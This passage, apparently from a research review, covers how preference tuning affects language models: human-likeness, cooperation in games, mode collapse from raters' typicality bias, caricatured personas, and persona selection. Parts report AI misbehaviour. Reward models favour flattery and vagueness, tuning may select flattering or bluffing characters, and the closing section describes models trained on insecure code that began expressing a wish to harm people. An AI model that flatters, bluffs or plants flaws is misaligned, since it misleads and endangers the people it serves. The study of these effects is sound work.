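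This penalty is heavy for overconfident predictions. If people choose option A 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 99% has a penalty of 1.39. Both models would be right 70% of the time if they had to name the likelier option. If post-training only made models more certain, it would therefore raise the penalty without changing accuracy. Binz and colleagues checked accuracy on the experiments with discrete choices and found that post-trained models were also less accurate, so greater certainty can't be the only cause of the higher penalty.

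The gap has widened in newer Qwen models. For models trained to follow instructions, it was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the widening reflects the effect of post-training. But these models all come from one company, and the trend doesn't show which part of its post-training changed.

The loss appeared in every area of behaviour studied, including risky choice, where Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart had found an advantage for post-trained models. The two studies used different measures and mixes of models, but in both, the base versions of the larger Qwen models did better than the post-trained versions. The loss was greatest in experiments on reasoning and language. Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct answers, and people often make mistakes in reasoning experiments,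 so a model can become less like people without any rater disapproving of human behaviour.

Further training can also make models more like people. Centaur, the model in the moral dilemmas study that was trained on psychology experiments, predicted behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks absent from its training. Telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and other details changed the fit by only −0.02 to 0.02.

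### Cooperation in economic games

Researchers can also have a model play a game itself, which tests its choices rather than its predictions. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first posted in 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues had GPT-4o play three games that 112 people had played in an earlier experiment. In their prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that choice before responding. In the trust game, the first player can give the second money, which grows when it is handed over, and the second decides whether to return some. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the second can reject it, leaving both with almost nothing.

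| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperate after the other player cooperates | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperate after the other player defects | 6% | 2% |
| Hand over money in the trust game | 44% | 97% |
| Return money in the trust game | 33% | 95% |
| Propose an equal split | 51% | 96% |

GPT-4o also responded less to incentives than people did. Across six versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, the share of people who cooperated when moving first ranged from 18% to 43%, while GPT-4o's cooperation rate ranged from 94% to 100%. In the trust game, the share of people who handed over money ranged from 18% to 62%, while GPT-4o's rate again stayed between 94% and 100%.

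The model cooperated 97% of the time when moving first, but it estimated that only 53% of other players would. The true figure was 30%, and the people estimated 33%. As with the witnesses to a crime, asking the model what others would do gives a better forecast than asking it to choose, though here the forecast was still too high.

This pattern fits the idea that raters reward cooperative answers, but Lu and colleagues didn't test a base model, so they can't show that tuning caused the pattern. They also found nearly the opposite in two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated and mostly acted as a purely self-interested player would.

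In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found similar extremes among 25 models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions, but the models mostly played repeated games, so the comparison is rough. Cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

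Excess cooperation is therefore not a general result of post-training. Affonso attributes the differences to each developer's training, which is plausible because a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. But without base models or details of the ratings, the results can't show whether or how raters contributed to the differences.

Models can also differ from people by playing better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found that leading models could use deeper strategies than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Such a model would represent human players poorly, even though it would be useful to someone who wanted to win.

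### Whether an assistant should behave like the average person

*BehaviorBench* (2026) treats simulating a person and making good decisions as separate tasks. In one of its games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects others to do the same, everyone picks 0, but people typically pick around 37 in the first round. A model that simulates a typical player should therefore pick 37, while an assistant trying to win for its user should use that prediction to pick about 25, which is two-thirds of 37.

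The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma. In one version in Lu and colleagues' study, players got 45 points each if both cooperated and 15 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 90 and the other got 10. Only 15% of second movers cooperated after the first mover cooperated, and 10% cooperated after the first mover defected. Against these people, a first mover would expect about 15 points from cooperating (0.15 × 45 + 0.85 × 10) and 22.5 from defecting (0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 15).

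In a second version, half of the people returned cooperation, and cooperating first would earn an expected 47.5 points, compared with 32 for defecting. GPT-4o cooperated at least 94% of the time in both versions, which would lose its user points in the first. Copying the average person would also lose points, because only 43% of people cooperated first in the second version, where cooperating had the higher expected score. An assistant playing for points should defect in the first version and cooperate in the second. If its user also cares about fairness, the assistant should take that into account, whatever most people would do.

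Models that behave like people are useful for studying human behaviour or practising how to respond to it. Binz and colleagues give the examples of simulated patients for training psychiatrists, forecasts of how the public will respond to a policy, and simulated students for planning lessons. A teacher can't learn to correct a typical mistake from a simulated student who never makes it. These uses also require models to reproduce behaviour that people disapprove of, which post-trained models can be especially bad at. In *SimBench*, even the best models often predicted answers about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies less accurately than if they had assumed an even split across the possible answers.

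## HelpSteer: raters' preference for familiar text

A representative pool of raters corrects for tastes that differ between groups, but not for a taste that nearly everyone shares. If people of every age, country and political party slightly prefer the more familiar of two equally good jokes, reweighting the raters won't remove that preference. Tuning on their ratings can then produce a model that keeps telling the same joke. Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value.

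Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025, not the Community Alignment team) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, is a major cause. They draw on several ideas from psychology. People tend to like things more just because they have seen them before, and they judge whatever comes easily to mind to be more likely. Text that is easy to process seems truer and better. People also accept information less critically when it fits their expectations.

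### Testing 6,874 pairs of answers

The researchers looked for this bias in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored chatbot answers for correctness, overall helpfulness and other qualities. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more familiar answer got the higher helpfulness score. They measured an answer's familiarity as its average log-probability per token under a base model, because base models assign higher probability to conventional writing.

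Their model of the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt.) They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When the gap in familiarity between two answers was one standard deviation, the more familiar one got the higher score about 59% of the time.

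Part of this effect may reflect good judgement by raters, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. The analysis also didn't adjust for length, which PRISM's participants rewarded strongly. α is an average over all raters, so it doesn't show that every group shares the bias. Text typical of the internet may be less familiar to raters in some countries than in others.

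Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets using five smaller base models. The preferred answer was more likely under these models in 52% to 62% of pairs, though the answers weren't matched for correctness. The pattern also appeared in the one dataset labelled by GPT-4, so replacing human raters with a language model wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### From a slight preference to a dominant answer

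Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of tuning gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Since $\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β, this simplifies to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

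Among equally useful answers, tuning therefore raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to sum to one.

Suppose a model starts out giving two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047 and 0.4⁶ about 0.004, the tuned model gives the answers 92% and 8% of the time. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40. The raters would hardly look biased, because they would choose the more familiar answer only 55% of the time. With five equally good answers that start at 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the most familiar ends up at 69% and the least familiar at 0.1%.

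The estimates from HelpSteer can't go straight into this formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, so the power would be 1.06 and a 60/40 split would barely change.

But the probabilities of long answers usually differ by far more than 60 to 40. In HelpSteer, a gap of one standard deviation in average log-probability multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.42. At β = 0.1, a reward with that bias would multiply the model's odds of writing the more familiar answer by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. So the bias may still be strong in long answers, but the example above best describes very short ones, such as a character's name.

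### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *verbalized sampling*, needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of asking for one. The most typical reply is then a list of different jokes rather than a single well-worn one. When the researchers asked a model for a joke about cars five times, it gave the same joke about a fork in the road every time. With verbalized sampling, it gave five different jokes.

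The table shows how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged across models, on a scale where 100 is the most varied:

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

On this automatic measure, a plain list achieves 59% to 89% of the improvement, so stating probabilities adds relatively little. Probabilities made more difference to human ratings. On a four-point scale of variety, judges rated stories at 2.74 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all the answers at once. Very small models may be unable to do verbalized sampling at all. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with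 1.5 billion parameters gave every outcome a probability of zero in 46 of 100 tasks.

More variety doesn't necessarily make a model more representative of people. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the average probabilities it gave closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. This suggests the method recovers something like the base model's distribution. People asked to name a state might answer quite differently, for instance by naming their own.

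A better test of representativeness uses real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Models played the person being persuaded in 200 of these, using the real participant's persona, while GPT-4.1 played the persuader. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and a program picked one. This brought donations closer to the real ones than ordinary prompting did, especially for larger models and reasoning models. GPT-4.1 matched a small Llama model that the researchers had trained on real conversations from the same dataset, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the median donation than the Llama model did. The simulated people now sometimes resisted or changed their minds, though they still used more complex language than real participants did.

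Asking a model to predict percentages worked better than simulating individuals for survey answers, and it also helps with predicting behaviour. *CogGym* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's predicted percentages were closer to people's responses than its own answers across ten runs in the vast majority of psychology experiments. *BehaviorBench* found the same tendency in other behavioural tasks.

### When reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

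A preference that raters share can also grow stronger between the ratings and the tuning, because reward models may rely on superficial features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to strengthen it while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data scored the same pairs.

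The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people mildly disliked.

Jargon shows how this might happen. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have turned this slight imbalance into a general rule, and on the test pairs for jargon, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. The training data favoured lists 65.5% of the time. In the test, both the reward models and people preferred lists even more often, and they disagreed only about 15% of the time, so a strong preference for a superficial feature isn't always a distortion.

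The people in the test had not labelled the training data, which also contains AI-generated labels. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between two sets of judges, rather than between raters and the models trained on their ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced average disagreement to 32.5% without recruiting new raters, by adding training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected. The models' scores on RewardBench barely changed, but disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

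### Is the training objective to blame?

Some researchers think that tuning would reduce variety even if raters had no preference for familiar text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a low β magnifies the effect of any difference in reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, tuning with β = 0.001, which they describe as common, makes the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The difference in reward could come from a real difference in quality or from random error in the reward model.

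But when two answers have exactly equal rewards, the same formula leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. The objective can therefore only magnify existing differences in reward, and typicality bias systematically creates such differences. Both explanations contribute to the power 1 + α/β, since α comes from the raters and the developer sets β. With α still at 0.5, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would turn the 60/40 split into 65/35 instead of 92/8.

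In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that variety can disappear even between answers with equal rewards. Suppose a model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that A and B earn a reward of 1 while C earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B are each 0.2 above average. Training strengthens each answer in proportion to this margin times the answer's current probability, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for A and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows, although both earn the same reward. Their proof covers training that only maximises reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimum would keep A and B at their original ratio.

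An experiment could separate the effect of raters' preference for familiar text from that of the objective. Researchers would tune the same starting model twice with the same β, once on ordinary rewards and once after subtracting the estimated effect of familiarity. The second model should keep much of its variety if typicality bias is the main cause, but both models should lose it if the objective is enough by itself. Repeating this at several values of β would show how much the two causes reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in ratings and the loss of variety in models, but did not run an experiment like this to connect them.

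Comparisons between training stages suggest that both explanations leave a large part of the loss unexplained. When Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 70B for poems, variety fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after training to imitate example answers, and to 10.8 after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference tuning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the timing depends on the training data. They measured how much outputs from versions of Olmo 3 7B varied in meaning across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

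| Version | Change after imitation | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version had imitated reasoning written by two other AI models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety, so that kind of training doesn't always cause a collapse. But their rewards mostly came from tasks such as maths and coding rather than from a model of raters' preferences.

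### Why so many characters are called Elias

The answers that become dominant are another clue to the cause, because typicality bias should favour answers that were already likely under the starting model, while other differences in reward could promote rare ones. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, using simple requests such as "Write a story." Half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias. The name was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels, and was also rare in the web text used to train Olmo 3's base model.

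Raters' familiarity with human writing therefore can't easily explain why the models overuse the name "Elias". Olmo's post-training data offers a partial explanation. Of its 78,958 stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words that the four models overused most, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse". The share was 3.0% in the examples for imitation and 8.0% among the preferred answers for DPO. Imitation could have made these words likely in the starting model, and preference tuning could then have amplified them. The counts don't rule out typicality bias in the base model, because a name can be rare in text overall but likely at the start of a story.

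Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, extended the evidence to 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Their measure is the probability that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories share a name:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$, and $N$ is the total number of named characters. The average was 7.3%, about what you would expect if a model used only 14 names equally often.

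None of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in official name records, except in French, where Leo topped both lists. Even there, Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters but only 0.7% of births.

Banning each model's 20 most-used names lowered the chance of a match to about 1.6%, but the models then repeated other names. One Gemma model used "Hemlock" 44 times. The models also invented more names, and the share of English characters with a real first name fell from 52% to 20%.

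Verbalized sampling worked better. The model wrote each story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program chose one set. This reduced matches by 89% on average. The probabilities and alternative sets seem to have mattered, because when models used placeholders but filled them in the ordinary way, Elara remained the most common name in 8 of 19 models. Adding a running count and rejecting overused names reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%.

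Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite raters' preference for familiar text as a root cause of the repetition, but they didn't examine the preference data used to tune the models. The success of verbalized sampling doesn't show that this preference is a cause, because asking a model for alternatives could restore variety whether the raters, the imitation examples or the training objective had removed it.

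## Simulated social groups: measuring caricature

Repetition matters more when the characters stand for real people. Researchers, designers and companion apps prompt models to speak as members of a social group, usually by naming the group. GPT-4 wrote forum comments on how to read guitar music as people of different genders. Its comments as a "nonbinary person" described learning the guitar as an empowering way to transcend the limits of gender, while its comments as a "man" praised a guide's step-by-step explanations.

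These comments come from *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), which introduced a way to measure caricature in such simulations. It adapts David Perkins's 1975 definition of caricature as exaggeration of the features that set a subject apart. The method first tests for *individuation*, meaning whether the simulated person can be told apart from a default one. Being distinguishable is not a flaw in itself, since groups do differ in their opinions. The method also tests for *exaggeration*, meaning whether the text stresses features of the persona beyond what the topic calls for.

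CoMPosT is named for the four dimensions that describe a simulation: context (the setting and the wording of the prompt), model, persona and topic. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout, with two main contexts, an online forum and an interview. They took the interview questions from OpinionQA and left out the multiple-choice options. Their 15 personas included a plain "person" as the default.

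### From 300 comments to one score

Take a nonbinary person commenting on how to dress for a funeral. The calculation needs three sets of 100 comments from GPT-4:

| Set | Persona | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Nonbinary person | Dressing for a funeral |
| Default persona | Person | Dressing for a funeral |
| Default topic | Nonbinary person | None given |

A program converts every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For individuation, a classifier learns to distinguish the target comments from the default-persona comments using 80% of each set, then classifies the remaining 40 comments. Its accuracy is the individuation score. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, so the target can't be a caricature and the calculation stops.

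To measure exaggeration, the researchers identify persona words, which are significantly more common in the default-topic set than in the default-persona set, and topic words, for which the reverse is true. Here the persona words included "gender", "identity" and "society", and the topic words included "funeral", "deceased" and "dark". The researchers represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. They then subtract the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words to get a direction that points from the topic towards the persona.

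The last step measures how closely each comment's embedding lines up with that direction, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). If $c$ is the average similarity for a set of comments, then

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{target}} - c_{\text{default persona}}}{c_{\text{default topic}} - c_{\text{default persona}}}$$

Suppose the averages are 0.1 for the target, −0.2 for the default persona and 0.4 for the default topic. The score is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the comments lie halfway between what GPT-4 writes about funeral clothes for the default persona and what it writes for a nonbinary person with no topic.

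### Which groups and topics scored highest

The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. "Man" and "woman" were the hardest to distinguish in the forum, while in the interviews its accuracy averaged above 95% for every persona. Differences in measured caricature therefore came mostly from the exaggeration score.

In the forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. The interviews gave nearly the same list, with the 80-year-old in place of the Black persona. General, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced the most caricature. The scores fell as Cheng and colleagues narrowed "health" in five steps, ending with detailed questions about mental health.

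Men and women had the lowest scores, but low scores don't rule out caricature. When given no topic, GPT-4 wrote about phones and laptops as a man and about vacuum cleaners as a woman. The persona words for "woman" therefore included "vacuum" and "suction", and a comment about family holidays could score low just because it didn't resemble text about vacuum cleaners. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the women's comments contained stereotypes despite their low scores.

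The measure also compares GPT-4 only with itself. A prompt saying that a nonbinary person posted a comment implies that gender is relevant to the comment, and a human writer might draw the same inference. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that prompting with names or an interview format consistently reduced stereotypes in personas' self-descriptions. But when researchers at Penn State compared more than 1,500 AI personas with real people of similar backgrounds, the personas still used more of the stereotyped language often applied to minority groups.

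Any gap between a persona and a default also depends on how the model portrays the default. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had three models fill in psychological questionnaires as people of different races, genders, ages and incomes. In Ministral-14B, Indigenous personas scored about 32 points higher on aggression than White ones, on a scale from 29 to 145. Its Indigenous score of 108 was close to the other models' 103 and 107, but its White score of 76 was well below their 97 and 94. The models agreed more on the stereotype of Asian men as submissive, with all three scoring them 5 to 12 points higher than White men on a scale from 16 to 80.

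### Accurate facts, constant cheerfulness

A portrayal can be relevant and factually accurate and still be a stereotype. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Persona-L, a system that simulates people with Down syndrome to help designers understand their needs. Its answers draw on a collection of public accounts. Ten caregivers and specialists each created three personas, for family, education and employment, and talked with one of them. They then discussed in interviews what had seemed accurate or stereotyped.

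Participants mostly found the content accurate. They recognised the visual schedules, checklists and social skills groups that the personas mentioned, and one thought a reference to Taylor Swift was realistic. They objected to the delivery, because the personas were cheerful whatever the subject. One participant complained that "everything has an exclamation point", and others felt that frustration and sadness were missing. The answers were also too long and polished, more like a job interview than a casual chat with a child.

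CoMPosT's score could easily miss this, because a relentlessly cheerful answer about cooking may still be mostly about cooking. Persona-L had its own stereotype detector, which achieved an F1 score of 99% on Down syndrome stereotypes. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But the test set contained only 34 such sentences, and GPT-4 had generated most of the Down syndrome examples from 30 seed sentences. The detector also judged one sentence at a time, and constant cheerfulness only becomes obvious over a conversation.

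Raters who reward friendly assistants may have contributed to this tone, but there are other possible causes. Persona-L's designers built it to emphasise abilities, and caregivers said that public accounts of Down syndrome are often celebratory too. The study can't separate these causes.

Other simulations have produced similarly upbeat stereotypes. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), posts by simulated disabled people moved from challenge through growth to acceptance, a pattern largely absent when models simulated people in general. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text in this dialect was more positive than human text but still carried stereotypes about Black Americans' upbringings. The paper suggests that post-training discourages openly racist language but leaves older associations from the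 training text in place, which would explain this combination but is untested.

### Caricatures in a simulated network

Exaggeration in individual personas can also distort how they interact. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built agents from respondents to a large US election survey and placed them on an imitation of Twitter. Each agent's private persona described one respondent's background, politics and interests. A respondent's rating of 10 or below out of 100 for a politician or group became "You hate" in the persona, and a rating of 90 or above became "You love".

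The main simulations ran 500 agents on GPT-4o mini for 5,000 steps, with ten repetitions of each condition. At each step, an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. If it reposted, it saw the author's public biography and decided whether to follow them.

The researchers removed partisan statements in three cumulative stages but always kept the respondent's ideology and main political concerns. Before the simulation, they also asked the agents how warmly they felt towards each party:

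| Persona | Gap in warmth between own party and the other | Ties between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points larger than in the survey | Almost none |
| Without loves and hates | Matches the survey | Little change |
| Also without party identity | Smaller than in the survey | Republican agents near the real rate |
| Also without 2020 vote | Smaller than in the survey | Democratic agents near it too |

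With full personas, nearly all the Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents said the same of Democrats. The agents' social ties were compared with a real Twitter network of US legislators, in which 21.5% of connections crossed party lines. Legislators are not typical users, so matching their network is weak evidence of realism. No version of the persona matched both the survey and the network.

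Removing the same statements only from the public biographies had little effect, so the division came mainly from the agents' private instructions rather than from what they learned about one another. A researcher who ran only the full personas might have attributed the division to the platform, even though a few sentences in the personas caused most of it.

Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the problem is salience. A survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them, and a persona turns every answer into an instruction that always applies. Telling half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it did not reduce political division. As the political statements disappeared, the agents divided more over soccer, but never as sharply as they had over politics.

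Some of the exaggeration came from the persona rather than the model, since a rating of 10 out of 100 isn't necessarily hatred. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) also found that models amplify the salient traits of political users, but attributed this to training rather than prompts. Both explanations could be right if the prompt determines which trait stands out and training determines how much the model exaggerates it. The network study shows only that the prompt matters, because the several models it used were all post-trained.

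### Who recognises a caricature

People may not notice a caricature of a group they don't know, so believability is a poor test for caricature. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have less personal experience with. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), realistic and consistent details led readers to mistake AI-written personas for human work.

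*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models describe groups the way outsiders do. Its human studies had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities. Members of each group answered as themselves, while outsiders and four models answered as if they were members. One question was what it is like to be, for example, a nonbinary person in American society today.

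The researchers compared the answers using six measures, which gave 24 comparisons per identity on that question. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the effect mostly disappeared for White people but remained for the other two groups. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The models showed no such pattern when judging whether a message was toxic.

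The proposed explanation is that training text that names a group is often written about its members rather than by them. But this experiment compared texts, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would have preferred the models' versions.

Studies that compare judges have mostly used other material. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), insiders and outsiders labelled the emotions in tweets, some rich in African American English. Insiders generally saw more emotion, but outsiders saw more disgust in the tweets with the most dialect. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) asked people how widespread national stereotypes were. For their own nationality, they gave positive stereotypes an average of 4.27 and negative ones 3.51. For other nationalities, the averages were almost equal, at 3.53 and 3.43. Insiders may therefore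 be more likely to accept a flattering stereotype, although the caregivers in the Down syndrome study were not.

Those caregivers weren't strictly insiders either, since nobody with Down syndrome judged the personas. Caregivers can bring their own assumptions. One thought that jobs like waiting tables were realistic only for "very high functioning" people.

Insiders also disagree about what counts as a harmful stereotype. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every AI-generated image of their country but called none demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealised picture to tourists. Ugandan evaluators thought the stereotypes in their images could harm tourism. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators assessing samples of African American Language agreed well on whether a native speaker seemed to have written them (0.62, where 0 is chance and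 1 is perfect), but not on whether they were stereotyped (−0.02).

### What raters might add

These studies measure caricature but do not trace it to raters. None of them had members of a social group and outsiders rate the same model-written portrayals and then tuned a model on each group's choices. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson state that they make no claim about training on human feedback.

The closest evidence compares models before and after tuning. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked the base and chatbot versions of Llama 2 70B about the positions of US political parties. The two versions gave the same response 40% of the time. Where they differed, the base model sometimes exaggerated Republican positions less. This fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that post-trained models overstate differences between groups while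 base models understate them. Neither comparison isolates the raters' influence from other effects of tuning.

Tuning a model to match people more closely might not reduce caricature. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), models that better matched individuals' values tended to do so by treating people with the same demographic traits alike. Five of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, relied on such stereotypes for all six traits tested.

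A representative pool of raters might not help small groups either. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population and 80% of its members prefer a more realistic portrayal of themselves to a caricature, while 60% of everyone else prefers the caricature. In a representative pool, the caricature would win 59% of comparisons. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either, the tuned model would write the caricature about 98% of the time. If only members of the group rated these portrayals, the tuned model would almost never write the caricature.

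## Fictional villains and ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality

Even when the prompt doesn't name a character, a chatbot plays the character of a polite, well-informed assistant. Its base model can play many others, from forum users to fictional villains. On one view, preference tuning makes some of these characters more likely and others less likely, rather than creating the assistant. Raters would then reward whichever character best fits their idea of how an assistant, a teacher or a villain should act.

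### Tuning as a choice among characters

Lambert quotes an early version of this idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in January 2023 that punishing a model for simulating bad characters leaves it with only one character, the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley considers "only one" misleading. He compares a base model to a stage that produces mechanical dolls to suit a play's opening. Training on example answers makes helpful assistants more likely to appear, but these assistants still vary, and an unusual prompt can still produce a different kind of character.

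Dearnaley imagines a company hiring Stephen King to write all the example answers. Every assistant would then be a Stephen King character and show some of his style. Reinforcement learning adds a different pressure by rewarding any character whose answers score well with the raters or the reward model trained on their choices. A flatterer or a confident bluffer may score as well as an expert.

The formula for the optimum of tuning shows how strong the selection can be. If the starting model answers prompt $x$ as character $c$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)$, the tuned model does so with probability

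$$\pi^*(c \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim c}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where the last term is an average over the answers that character would give. Suppose someone asks for a playful explanation of the tides. The starting model answers as a plain expert 90% of the time and as a whimsical one 10% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the whimsical expert. If all of a character's answers earn the same reward, tuning with β = 0.1 raises the whimsical expert's share from 10% to about 86%.

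The character's other habits become more common too. If the whimsical expert mentions goblins in 5% of its answers and the plain one never does, the share of all answers that mention goblins rises from 0.5% to 4.3%, even if no rater cared about them.

### Which parts have evidence

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out Anthropic's version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. Some of their best evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for. These models also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code no longer had this effect when researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code. That makes sense if training favours the kind of character who would give such an answer, because someone who secretly plants security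 flaws is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions.

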